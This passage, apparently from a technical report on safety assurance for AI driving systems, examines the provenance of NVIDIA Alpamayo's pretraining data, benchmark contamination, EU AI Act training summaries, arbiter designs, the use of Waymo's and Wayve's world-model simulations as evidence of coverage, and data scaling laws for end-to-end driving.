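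## NVIDIA's Alpamayo and the unknown contents of its pretraining data

An assessor can search a fleet's logs because the developer still has them. But a vision-language-action model (VLA) has also learned from images and text that the carmaker may never have had. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a good VLA to examine because NVIDIA publishes the finished networks and a fair amount about how it trained them.

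### From camera images to a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the first model in the family, which NVIDIA now calls Alpamayo 1 Nano. It produces a path in three steps:

1. An encoder converts recent images from several cameras into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. The backbone, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason, takes these tokens and the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation of what the car should do. It might write that the car should slow down because a cyclist ahead is moving out around a parked van.
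3. A smaller network, the action expert, produces a matching series of accelerations and curvatures. These give 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds.

NVIDIA compared this model with one that produced only a path. This model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases. In closed-loop simulation, its car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These gains show the value of the reasoning step and the training behind it, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web pretraining.

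Alpamayo 2 Super followed in August 2026. It has 34 billion parameters, 32 billion of them in the backbone, and can use cameras that cover all directions. It is too large to run in a car. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact page about the Alpamayo family, describes it as a teacher model that runs in a data centre. Developers distil it by training a much smaller network to reproduce its outputs or internal features. NVIDIA's Matt Cragun said the onboard version has about 2 billion parameters, according to Nikkei Business's report on a Japanese summit on end-to-end driving (2026). NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled models around the end of 2026 or early 2027, so there is no record yet of how they perform for customers.

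### Tracing the model back to the web

The ancestry of Alpamayo 2 Super is public. The table separates it from the training data, about which much less is known.

| Model | What it started from | Data added at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard model, about 2 billion parameters | Documented in general: an Alpamayo teacher | Unknown: each developer chooses its own |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Documented: Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner | Partly documented: volume and type, but no countries or conditions |
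| Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner | Documented: Qwen3-VL-32B | Partly documented: counts by task, and some named datasets |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, from Alibaba | Documented: a Qwen3 language model and an image encoder | Unknown beyond general categories |

NVIDIA's model card *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) lists about 115,000 hours of multi-camera video and 3.7 million written explanations for the driving stage. NVIDIA acknowledges on its fact page that it describes this corpus "by modality and volume only". An assessor can't tell from these totals whether the corpus contains any snow. The card gives the deployment geography as "Global", but this is hardly an ODD, since NVIDIA also calls for further testing with data from the intended use.

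NVIDIA has also published about 1,700 hours of driving, in 306,152 clips of 20 seconds. The clips come from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities, an average of about 40 minutes per city, and NVIDIA says they cover a variety of traffic, weather and obstacles. Anyone who accepts the licence can search them for the conditions in an ODD. But the collection is only 1.5% as large as the private corpus, and NVIDIA treats it as separate, so its mix of countries and weather may not match the training data.

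The written explanations are an incomplete record of the conditions in the data. Under the labelling rules in *Alpamayo-R1*, annotators record weather, construction or a school bus only if it directly influenced the driving decision. The rules are meant to stop the model from citing sunny weather or a wide road as a reason when it was not one. This makes sense for teaching a model to reason, but it can leave rain unrecorded, so counting the explanations that mention rain would underestimate how much rain the data contain.

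The technical report *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes the backbone's training in more detail. NVIDIA started from Qwen3-VL-32B and trained it on about 24.2 million additional samples. Most of these are general. For example, 43% of the 22 million samples in the first stage teach the model to read text in images. The second stage includes more than 10,000 driving videos in which people labelled the weather, lighting and road conditions, along with the driver's decision. Software labelled about 1.1 million other videos in that stage, so human labels for ODD conditions cover only about 1% of these videos.

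NVIDIA used another AI model to remove poor samples, then checked whether this had distorted the balance between skills such as reading text and locating objects. A developer could run the same check for rain, night or roundabouts, but only if the samples were labelled for those conditions.

NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* model card (2026) counts 393 dataset entries and names 11 of them. The largest named web source is a set of 340 million YouTube clips. The backbone's two training stages included only about 2.1 million videos, so almost all of these clips must have gone to the other half of Cosmos 3, which generates video. NVIDIA froze the backbone during the generator's initial training, so the clips used at that stage did not change it. Most of the web data that is easiest to identify therefore did not shape Alpamayo.

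The training data becomes largely untraceable at Qwen3-VL. Alibaba's technical report describes kinds of material, such as captioned web images, documents that mix text and pictures, and video, and gives a total of roughly two trillion tokens for the multimodal training. The underlying language model had already been trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text. Alibaba has not published an inventory that would let someone find images of level crossings, or even confirm that there are any.

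Some of the training data also came from other models. Cosmos-Reason learned partly from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, and *Alpamayo-R1* gives Qwen3-VL as an example of a model used to label driving clips automatically. If a labeling model regularly misreads temporary road signs, its mistakes can enter Alpamayo's training through the labels, even if the developer has a record of every image.

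### What web pretraining adds

Pretraining is meant to help with the rare, complex events that NVIDIA considers the hardest problem for automated vehicles. For example, a fleet may never have recorded a horse on a motorway, but the web has many pictures of horses and text about how they behave.

A clean test would be to train the same network twice on the same driving data, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, and compare the two in unfamiliar conditions. NVIDIA's published benchmark table for Alpamayo 2 Super doesn't include this comparison, but some of its results, and some for Cosmos 3, provide partial evidence.

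LingoQA is a benchmark of questions about driving videos. NVIDIA reports that Qwen3-VL-32B scored 72.2 on it without NVIDIA's additional training, and that Alpamayo 2 Super scored 79.2. Qwen3-VL therefore already had most of the ability to answer such questions. But when NVIDIA asked both models to mark the objects they were referring to, the average overlap with the correct boxes was 0.17 for Qwen3-VL and 0.71 for Alpamayo, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that gap may be because Alpamayo had seen NVIDIA's camera layout and labelling conventions in training.

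*Cosmos 3* reports a wider driving score that combines LingoQA with two internal tests. One involves classifying a video as showing a collision, a near collision or neither. The other involves classifying a car's behavior at a stop sign into one of five categories. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 40.7 overall. If this is a simple average, and its LingoQA score was again 72.2, it averaged about 25% on the two internal tests. Random guessing would average about 27%, so the model apparently couldn't tell a crash from a near miss, even though it could discuss driving scenes fluently.

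The Cosmos 3 backbone scored 79.3 after NVIDIA's training, which included more than 24,000 dashcam videos of events such as collisions and hard braking. Its score on general tests rose only from 72.8 to 73.7. The improvement on driving came from data that NVIDIA chose for the purpose, which is broadly consistent with an older coverage argument. The stop-sign test is small, though, with ten videos per answer, so a single video changes the result by two percentage points.

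GPT-5.5, which OpenAI didn't build for driving, scored 0.502 on NVIDIA's benchmark of reasoning about unusual driving scenes, while Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433. This is the best published evidence for broad pretraining, and it suggests that driving data alone don't produce the best explanations of unusual scenes. But the benchmark grades written reasoning, and a model that reasons well may still plan an unsafe path.

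A larger backbone has not clearly improved the proposed paths either. Alpamayo 2 Super has more than three times as many parameters as its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, and was trained on 44% more driving video. In an open-loop test on 1,434 difficult samples, each model proposed six paths, and NVIDIA measured the average distance between the best one and the path the human drove. This average fell from 0.916 to 0.911 metres. In closed-loop simulation, the score rose from 1.37 to 1.50, but the stated uncertainty ranges overlap.

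Distillation makes the benefit even harder to establish for a production car. Suppose the teacher handles a loose horse well because of what it learned from the web. The onboard model learns from the teacher's responses to particular clips, so if none of them contains a horse or anything similar, this ability may not carry over. The smaller network may also lack the capacity to keep it. The carmaker should therefore test the onboard model itself, since the teacher's good results may not hold for it.

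Distillation does let the carmaker design a dataset. The carmaker could list its ODD conditions, choose clips for each and record which ones it used. This would restore part of the coverage argument, but the teacher supplies the answers, and the carmaker doesn't know in which conditions those answers are reliable.

### DriveBench and answers without images

NVIDIA presents the written explanations as a way to inspect driving decisions, but they help only if the model bases them on what the cameras show. Xie, Kong and colleagues tested this for a range of vision-language models in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), which introduced the DriveBench benchmark.

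The benchmark tested 12 models on the same kinds of driving questions under 17 settings. One setting used clean images, 15 used images degraded by problems such as bad weather, motion blur or camera faults, and one provided no image. The benchmark has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs on perception, prediction, planning and explanation.

The models often gave plausible answers even when the images were badly degraded or missing, relying on general knowledge and clues in the question. This can work surprisingly well because driving is repetitive. A model asked what a car on an open road should do next can answer "keep going" without using the image. Common scoring methods also reward answers that sound reasonable. Wu and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the models understand the meaning of scenes well but are weak at spatial reasoning and long-term planning. Qwen3-VL's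 low score for locating objects in NVIDIA's test fits this pattern.

This is a serious problem for a coverage argument, because if a model can answer questions about fog correctly without seeing the fog, its score is not evidence of how it would drive in fog. More encouragingly, the researchers also found that models can detect to some extent when an image is degraded. A developer could use this to make the car slow down or hand over control, but would first have to show that the detection is reliable in each condition.

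None of the 12 models was Alpamayo, which NVIDIA trained specifically to connect its explanations with its driving. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between the two by 37%. That measures whether the car does what the explanation says, so a model that describes a nonexistent pedestrian and then brakes for it would still count as consistent. NVIDIA (2026) warns that a smaller Cosmos 3 reasoner may describe things that aren't there when its input is long or complex.

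NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) announced two public challenges that go beyond DriveBench in other ways. One tests reasoning about rare scenes, and the other measures how long a model can drive in simulation without causing an incident. An assessor could combine them with DriveBench's method by removing a pedestrian from the images, or blacking out one camera, and checking that both the explanation and the path change as they should.

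### Benchmark contamination

Unknown pretraining data also make test results less reliable. If a model saw test material in training, which is called contamination, a good score may partly reflect memory. Public driving datasets such as nuScenes have been online for years. Their images appear in papers and tutorials, and researchers have written many sets of questions and answers about them. Any of this could be in a large web collection used for pretraining.

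Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the model's pretraining data included 200 of them with their answers. The model gets 95% of those right and 70% of the others. Its overall score is 75%, five points higher than its score on new questions. The difference could decide whether the model passes a safety threshold, and nobody can correct for it without knowing which 200 questions the data included.

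The risk varies with the kind of test. Question-and-answer benchmarks are the most exposed because the questions and answers are both text. A recorded path is usually a list of coordinates in a data file, and a web crawler is less likely to have paired it with the right images. Closed-loop tests are safer still, since the car soon reaches positions that are not in the original recording, but the model could still have an advantage on streets it has seen before.

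NVIDIA's main driving tests for Alpamayo 2 Super use scenes from datasets that the company published. It has held back the test portion of its reasoning labels for the public challenge, which keeps the answers private. For a safety case, the simplest precaution is to record new drives after the model's training ends, on the roads where the car will operate. Carmakers need such recordings anyway to test each condition.

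### The AI Act's summary of training content

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-weight models, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. It is separate from Article 10, which covers the data of high-risk systems and applies to cars only indirectly.

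The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers state the approximate amount of each type of data, name the large public datasets and describe the others in general terms. They also list the top 10% of web domains by volume of content taken, or fewer for small companies, and indicate whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data.

NVIDIA's model card for Alpamayo 2 Super gives an idea of how coarse the amounts can be. Like the template, it uses broad bands, and places the training video between 10,000 and 1 million hours. The ends of that band differ by a factor of 100. (The card adds the more precise figure of 115,000 hours separately.)

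Such a summary could not support a claim about an operating domain. If it listed a popular photo-sharing site, an assessor could infer that the model was probably trained on images of snowy roads, but not how many, from which countries, or with what captions. The template organises data by source, with nothing to link those sources to the conditions that define an ODD.

The summary could be somewhat more useful for detecting contamination. If it names a driving dataset, the assessor knows not to rely on tests from that dataset. But a dataset it doesn't name may still have been used in training, either because it was too small to be named or because copies of its images came from other sites.

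A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model has to describe only the data it adds. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company generally becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A complete account of the data behind Alpamayo would therefore need separate summaries from Alibaba and NVIDIA, and a carmaker that distils a small driving model might not have to publish a summary.

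### A second driving stack and an arbiter

NVIDIA's answer to these doubts is to run two driving systems side by side in the car, which doesn't require knowing the pretraining data. As Cragun described it at the September 2026 summit, a classical stack and a reasoning stack each propose a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one. At the same event, a PwC consultant called the combination of conventional rules and end-to-end AI the industry's mainstream approach.

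The company also tests the finished system. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues derive safety requirements from the ODD and choose test data to match the driving expected of customers. They also look for gaps in these data and send out vehicles to fill them. One example requirement allows a single serious conflict at intersections per 20,000 hours. They warn that a system can meet its overall target while its failures are concentrated in one group of people or situations. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has assessed NVIDIA's safety planning for a Level 4 system, but not yet the finished car.

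With an arbiter, the carmaker doesn't need to show that the reasoning stack is always right, only that the car rarely follows it when it is wrong. If r is the rate at which the reasoning stack proposes a dangerous path and m is the share of those paths that the arbiter wrongly selects, the rate of dangerous paths from this source is

rate = r · m

Suppose r is one per 1,000 hours in ordinary conditions and one per 100 hours in strong glare, which makes up 1% of driving. An arbiter that stops 99.9% of these paths everywhere would let one through about every 920,000 hours. If it stops only 90% in glare and 99.9% elsewhere, one gets through about every 91,000 hours, and 91% of those that get through do so in glare.

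This is quite likely in practice, because glare can affect everything that relies on the cameras. If the classical stack and the arbiter both miss a pedestrian, both may accept a path through that pedestrian. Radar or lidar would help if the arbiter uses them. The carmaker therefore still needs evidence for each condition, but now has to collect it for the arbiter as well.

Arbitration is harder when the two stacks disagree for a good reason. If a police officer is waving cars through a red light, the classical stack might propose to stop while the reasoning stack proposes to go. Always preferring the classical stack is easy to defend, but it gives up the reasoning model's advantage in the unusual situations NVIDIA built it for. An arbiter that sometimes prefers the reasoning stack has to recognise when an officer's signal is real, and if it uses another pretrained model to do so, that model's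 training data raises the same question of provenance.

A simpler arbiter could enforce physical limits, such as staying on the road and keeping a safe distance from every detected object. Engineers could specify and test these checks without knowing anything about web data. The checks would catch many dangerous paths, but would miss decisions that are physically possible but wrong, such as passing a stopped school bus.

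The arbiter therefore makes provenance less important in conditions where physical checks are enough and the classical stack can drive safely by itself. There, a carmaker can apply the older coverage argument to the classical stack and the arbiter, and treat the reasoning stack as an optional improvement. For conditions that only the reasoning stack can handle, the carmaker would have to show through tests in those conditions that the reasoning stack is safe, or leave those conditions out of the ODD.

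## Waymo's and Wayve's generated driving data as evidence of coverage

A carmaker may have no recordings of a loose horse or a flooded street with which to test its driving system, but a world model can generate such scenes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, and Wayve, a British driving-software company, both use world models to produce scenes that their fleets have rarely or never recorded. Developers can use these scenes to train or test a driving system. They might also want to count the scenes as proof that their data cover a condition, but that is much harder to justify.

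### How a driving world model produces a scene

Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GAIA-2*, describe one of Wayve's models in detail. It works in four steps:

1. Encoding. A network compresses the video from each camera. It turns 24 frames into a grid of numbers 384 times smaller than the original.
2. Conditioning. An engineer specifies the car's speed and the curvature of its path, and places other road users as 3D boxes. Further settings include the country, weather, time of day, speed limit, lanes, crossings and traffic lights. A text prompt can add features that the settings lack, such as mountains.
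3. Generation. The model starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps, until it has a compressed scene that fits the conditions.
4. Decoding. Another network turns the compressed scene into matching video for up to five cameras.

To train the model, Wayve mixes a real compressed scene x with random noise ε:

x_τ = τ · x + (1 − τ) · ε

The mixture goes from pure noise at τ = 0 to the real scene at τ = 1. The model learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the scene, and follows these predictions to generate a new scene. For a longer drive, it uses the latest frames it generated as the starting point for the next ones.

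GAIA-2 takes the car's speed and the curvature of its path as inputs. If a driving system supplies these at each step, the generated video responds to its decisions, which makes a closed-loop test possible. But because the car's motion is an input, an icy road in the video won't make the car skid. A separate model of the tyres and road surface has to calculate the skid first.

Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Because Genie 3 had already learned from a very large and varied set of videos, the Waymo World Model can show things no Waymo car has encountered, such as an elephant or a tornado. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place.

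### What engineers can vary and how realistic the results are

Wayve launched GAIA-3, successor to GAIA-2, in December 2025. In *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, James (2025) reported that it has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and ten times as much training data. NVIDIA has published the most about the effects of training on generated data. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted the company's general world model to driving using about 20,000 hours of recordings.

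| Model | Output | What engineers can vary | Published evidence of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-2 | Video from up to five cameras | The car's motion, other road users, weather, time of day, road layout, country, camera positions | Measures of image and motion quality, which improved during training |
| GAIA-3 | Video | Similar conditions, plus safety-critical "what-if" versions of scenes | Five times fewer rejected synthetic tests; agreement with real driving, but no figure for it |
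| Waymo World Model | Camera and lidar | The car's motion, road layout, traffic lights, other road users, weather, time of day, anything in a text prompt | Example videos, no figures |
| Cosmos-Drive | Video from up to six cameras, and lidar | Road layout, other road users, the car's path, weather, time of day | A filter rejected only 3% of clips; tests of other models trained on the output |

These figures are weak evidence that a driving system would behave the same way in a generated scene as in a real one. GAIA-2's measures compare the look and movement of generated and real video, and check that road users appear where the engineer placed them. Russell and colleagues found that the model's validation loss, its average prediction error on withheld data, matched human preferences best. But people may prefer a video in which a distant cyclist's lamp is slightly too bright, even though that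 error could change whether the car brakes. The fivefold drop in rejected tests is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, because it could be a fall from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

Waymo acknowledges that quality becomes harder to maintain as a simulation gets longer, and has built a more efficient version of its model for longer scenes. Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift over time in Genie 4, which it released in October 2026 (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). In a simulated driving test, a pedestrian could walk behind a van and never reappear, so a system that would have hit the pedestrian could pass.

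### Generated data for training

Ren and colleagues start from a real recording with labelled lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. They draw these labels as a simple video, and a language model rewrites the description of the scene for seven conditions: golden hour, morning, night, rain, snow, sun and fog. The world model then generates a new video from the drawn labels and each description. Because the layout stays the same, the original labels apply to the new video without further annotation.

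NVIDIA has released 81,802 such clips, made from 5,843 real ones. Each file name gives the source recording, the segment and the weather, so an engineer can trace every clip to a condition, which few fleet recordings allow. But the collection contains only 5,843 original traffic situations. The vehicles in the generated snow also keep the paths and speeds they had in the original weather, so a network that learns to plan from these clips may learn to drive on snow as if the road were dry.

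The table shows some of the results. In each case the researchers tested on real recordings.

| Task and amount of real training data | Real data only | With generated data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lane detection in rain, F1 (2,000 clips) | 0.458 | 0.506 |
| Lane detection in fog, F1 (2,000 clips) | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Vehicle detection by camera, average precision (20,000 clips) | 0.459 | 0.489 |
| Object detection by lidar, average precision (2,000 clips) | 0.289 | 0.297 |
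| Error in the planned path, lower is better (135,000 clips) | 1.026 | 0.976 |

The gains are moderate. For lane detection, ordinary image filters that imitate rain and fog achieved about half the improvement, with scores of 0.483 and 0.551. More generated data did not always help. On the Waymo Open Dataset, one measure of vehicle detection rose from 0.446 to 0.459 with one generated clip for every two real ones, but fell to 0.439 with equal numbers. Lidar detection improved for buses and got slightly worse for cars.

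In another experiment, 1,000 real clips plus generated data performed about as well as 9,300 real clips. But NVIDIA made the generated clips from the labelled layouts of 52,000 other real recordings, so a company with only 1,000 recordings could not repeat the result.

Generated data were most useful for a weakness the engineers already knew about. They found 1,000 recordings of sharp left turns or pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, kept 400 for testing, and generated about 3,000 variants of the rest. Adding these variants, which made up at most 2% of the training set, reduced the path error around vulnerable road users from 0.774 to 0.692, while the error on ordinary driving barely changed (0.920 to 0.923).

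*SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 CVPR conference, generated a different kind of variety by changing the car's position and heading in 100,000 real scenes. It moved the car up to 20 metres along the road and 2 metres sideways, and turned it by up to 20 degrees. The new views came from 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded street from many small coloured blobs and can show it from new positions. The surrounding vehicles reacted according to simple rules. Either a rule-based planner supplied a good path from the new position, or software scored the paths that the driving model was considering. The larger of the two generated datasets has 237,000 scenes.

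The best result was a rise from 38.3 to 46.9 on navhard, a benchmark of difficult scenes. But navhard includes 4,164 scenes rendered by the same technique, so some of the gain may come from training on rendered images. On navhard's 244 real scenes, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 5.3 points. On navtest, which has 12,146 real scenes, the largest gain was 2.9 points, from 81.5 to 84.4, compared with a score of 90.3 for human drivers.

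In one comparison in the supplement to *SimScale*, image quality affected the score, which was 42.9 with sharper reconstructions and 41.6 with poorer ones. One driving model's score for smooth driving in the rendered scenes fell from 70.6 to 42.9, and the supplement attributes some loss of comfort to the limits of the rule-based planner.

SimScale shows the car in positions that careful human drivers rarely get into, such as drifting out of the lane, but it adds no new weather, roads or countries. The added positions are useful because a dataset could include every condition in the ODD and still lack them. They don't supply any conditions the dataset is missing.

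A developer can train on generated rain without proving that it is realistic, as long as the system then performs better in real rain. The developer can't check for that improvement in a condition it has no real recordings of.

### What a simulated test has to show

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles in the EU, allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence if they show that it is credible. It names five properties:

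- capability: what the simulation can represent, and the risks of relying on it;
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data;
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are;
- usability: what training and experience its users need;
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits an assessment of the driving system within its ODD.

Engineers can inspect a conventional simulator's formulas for braking or reflected light. GAIA-2's world model has 8.4 billion learned parameters that nobody can check this way, so engineers must judge its correctness mainly by comparing its output with real driving.

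Those comparisons should cover outcomes as well as images. Suppose a car came too close to another road user in 10 of 1,000 real drives in rain. The developer recreates all 1,000 drives in simulation and again finds 10 close encounters, but only 6 occur in the same drives. The overall rates match, even though the simulator missed 4 real close encounters and produced 4 that never happened. A developer should therefore publish both the overall rates and the drive-by-drive agreement for each condition in the ODD. James reports Wayve's statement that GAIA-3 tests closely mirror real results, but it doesn't specify which kind of agreement Wayve measured.

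When a developer has no real drives in a condition, one way to build trust in the simulator is to withhold a recorded condition from training and test the simulator on it. For example, the developer could train the world model without any snow, generate snowy drives, and compare the driving system's results in them with its results in real snow. Similar results across several withheld conditions would be some reason to trust the model with a condition that nobody has recorded. Russell and colleagues did something similar for places, excluding certain regions from training and using them for validation, but they measured video quality, not driving outcomes. The test is harder to run on a model like Waymo's, because engineers would also have to remove snow from Genie 3's pretraining videos.

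An engineer could also check physical effects separately. Rain weakens lidar returns because wet surfaces absorb some of the light. When Ren and colleagues generated lidar scans for rainy conditions, the scans lost more points, as expected. An engineer could compare the size of that loss with measurements from a rain chamber.

The behaviour of other road users is probably the hardest part to validate. In one GAIA-2 example, Wayve's engineers made the car steer into oncoming traffic, and the oncoming vehicle swerved to avoid it. Real drivers often swerve, but not always. Ordinary fleet recordings contain very few collisions, so a world model could easily learn that other drivers nearly always get out of the way. A dangerous driving system would then look safer in simulation than it is on the road.

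Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* finds that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. Wayve and the University of Warwick are working on this problem in DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project to validate the use of generative world models in safety evaluation.

### Why generated clips cannot complete a coverage count

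The emergency-braking illustration had 9,765,625 combinations of conditions, far more than a million fleet clips could cover. A world model could generate a ten-second clip for each one, about 27,000 hours of video in total, which is within reach of a large company. The dataset would then meet Rabe's definition of completeness, which requires at least one data point for every scenario.

However, the label on each clip records what the engineer requested, which may differ from what the model produced. A model trained on little footage of freezing rain may produce ordinary rain with a colder-looking sky. Someone would have to check the clips against their labels, and a vision-language model trained on equally little freezing rain would be unreliable for this.

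A full count therefore reflects the generator's settings more than the conditions on the road, so assessing coverage requires examining the generator's own training data. Wayve trained GAIA-2 on 25 million two-second sequences, about 14,000 hours, recorded in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. It balanced these data across combinations of features, such as weather and location, so it must have fairly good records of what they contain. Waymo says only that Genie 3 was pretrained on an extremely large and diverse set of videos. The same lack of provenance makes Alpamayo's web data untraceable.

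Generated clips also don't show how often a condition occurs, because the engineer decides how many to make. As with log mining, someone has to think of the condition first.

A developer can more modestly claim that it tested the system in a named condition, using a simulator whose results match real driving in that condition. This claim supports testing by condition, the fifth step of the older argument.

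### When driver, simulator and critic share a blind spot

Waymo uses a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that tests the Driver, and a Critic that looks for poor driving. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, all three draw on one Waymo Foundation Model. The company adapts this model into a large teacher for each task, then distils each teacher into a smaller model efficient enough to run in a car or across hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

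Sharing a model is efficient because any improvement to it can benefit all three parts, but a gap in the model can also affect all three. If the foundation model has never learned to represent a fallen power line, the Driver may ignore the line, the Simulator may never generate one, and the Critic may not flag an error when the car drives over it.

Suppose there are 1,000 rare conditions and the Driver mishandles 100 of them. The virtual test, which consists of the Simulator and the Critic, cannot detect failures in 100 of the 1,000. If the two sets of 100 are independent, they overlap in about 10 conditions, so the test catches about 90 of the Driver's 100 failures.

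Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 conditions are missing from the shared model, and both the Driver and the test fail in all of them. Each still fails in 100 conditions overall. But the test now catches only about 47 of the Driver's failures, and 53 remain. In general, if each fails in a share p of the conditions and s is the share that both miss because of the common model, the share of undetected failures is

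u = s + (p − s)² / (1 − s)

The second term is the overlap that occurs by chance among the other conditions. With p = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Conditions missing from the shared model | Driver failures the test catches | Driver failures that remain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 | 82 | 18 |
| 50 | 47 | 53 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

A developer who measured the Driver and the test separately would find the same 10% failure rate in every row. More simulation wouldn't reveal the difference either. Jamie Shotton, Wayve's chief scientist, told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that GAIA-2 allows "infinitely more tests than we can do in the real world". Extra tests are valuable for conditions the model represents well, but they would not uncover a condition it cannot generate.

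Wayve has a weaker form of the same dependence. GAIA-2 can generate variations of a scene from a summary produced by one of Wayve's own driving models. If that model represents two different situations identically, the summary loses the distinction, and the variations may never test it. Engineers can avoid this by specifying the scene directly. However, GAIA-2 learned to place road users from 3D boxes produced by an automatic detector, so its training examples include no boxes for road users the detector missed.

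### How well Waymo's safeguards answer the objection

Waymo's design partly addresses this in several ways. The foundation model passes on learned internal vectors, as UniAD does, but it also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a map of the road. These allow checks that don't depend on a learned judgement. In simulation, for example, the position of each pedestrian is already recorded, so software can calculate whether the car's path crosses it. If the Driver fails to recognise the pedestrian, a geometric check still records the collision, even if the Critic would have rated the driving as acceptable.

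This is a strong safeguard for any object the Simulator can produce, but it doesn't help with objects nobody has placed in the scene. It also fails to catch paths that are physically clear but wrong, as would the physical limits that an arbiter could enforce on NVIDIA's reasoning stack. Waymo gives the example of a lane past a burning vehicle, where a vision-language model within the foundation model provides the warning to turn around or take another route.

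On the road, a separate validation layer verifies each path the Driver proposes. As with NVIDIA's arbiter, its independence from the learned model depends on whether it uses raw lidar or radar measurements or only the objects that model has detected. Waymo doesn't specify which it uses, but says the learned model produces some of the signals for validation.

The World Model may also have slightly different gaps from the Driver, because it builds on Genie 3, while Waymo trained the Driver's vision-language component using Gemini, Google's general AI model. But Genie 3 and Gemini come from the same company and may have been trained on some of the same videos, so an assessor shouldn't assume that they are independent. A better test would be to take real incidents that the Driver failed to predict and count how many the Simulator can reproduce and the Critic flags. Waymo could also run its Driver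 in another company's simulator, or have people review a random sample of drives that the Critic classified as normal.

Waymo's best evidence of coverage is its record of nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026. The company writes that no amount of simulation can replace this experience. A crash on a real road is evident whether or not the foundation model represents its cause. A condition that occurs once per billion miles would have only about an 18% chance of appearing in 200 million miles, so the record provides almost no evidence about any single condition that rare. But if there were 100 such conditions, the cars would be expected to encounter them about 20 times in total. If the Waymo Driver had crashed each time, the crashes would appear in the record even if nobody had listed the conditions in advance.

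The road record therefore puts an upper bound on the harm that unlisted conditions can be causing, but only in places and weather where the cars have driven. Waymo wants the World Model to help it expand into new places and environments, where that record is least informative and the company has the fewest real drives to check the simulator against.

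## Experiments on how driving performance grows with data

If driving improves predictably as training data grow, a developer might not need to list operating conditions. It could collect data until the system was safe enough, trusting that a large enough dataset would include the conditions that matter. Several companies have tested whether the improvement is predictable by training similar models on larger and larger datasets and fitting a curve, known as a scaling law, to the results.

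### How much data it takes to halve an error

Most of these curves are power laws:

error = k · D^(−b)

D is the amount of training data, k is a constant, and b sets how quickly the error falls. Every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured b for an end-to-end model that plans from cameras and lidar. The team, which includes researchers from the carmaker Li Auto, collected about 4 million short demonstrations of human driving, more than 30,000 hours in total. They trained the model on six amounts of data, from 10,000 demonstrations to all 4 million, and compared its planned paths with those of human drivers in 1,300 test recordings. The fitted value of b was 0.188, so a doubling of the data cut the error by about 12%. Halving the error would take

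2^(1/0.188) ≈ 40

times as much data. Starting from 30,000 hours, that means 1.2 million hours, and halving the error again would take 48 million. Tesla's fleet drives that many hours in about 11 days, but storing them and training on them would be far harder. The calculation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape well beyond the data behind it.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a curve that flattens. At NVIDIA, they trained a simple network on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than 10 countries, and kept the training and test regions separate. From a camera image, the car's current motion and a navigation command, the network predicted the next three seconds of driving. Their best fit for the error at the end of the path, scaled so that the error with 16 hours of data is about 1, adds a floor:

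error = 0.543 + 1.358 · D^(−0.396)

D is in hours. Because the floor is above 0.5, no amount of data would halve the error of the 16-hour model. At 8,192 hours the fitted error is 0.581, so unlimited data would reduce it by only about 7% more. The team calculated that a 1% improvement would take around 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000.

Even these figures may be too low. When the team fitted the curve to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that reaching the error actually achieved with 8,192 hours would take only 4,793 hours, or 2,789 for turns. The floor also depends on the network. One with a larger image encoder matched the smaller network's best result with only about 3,000 hours of data.

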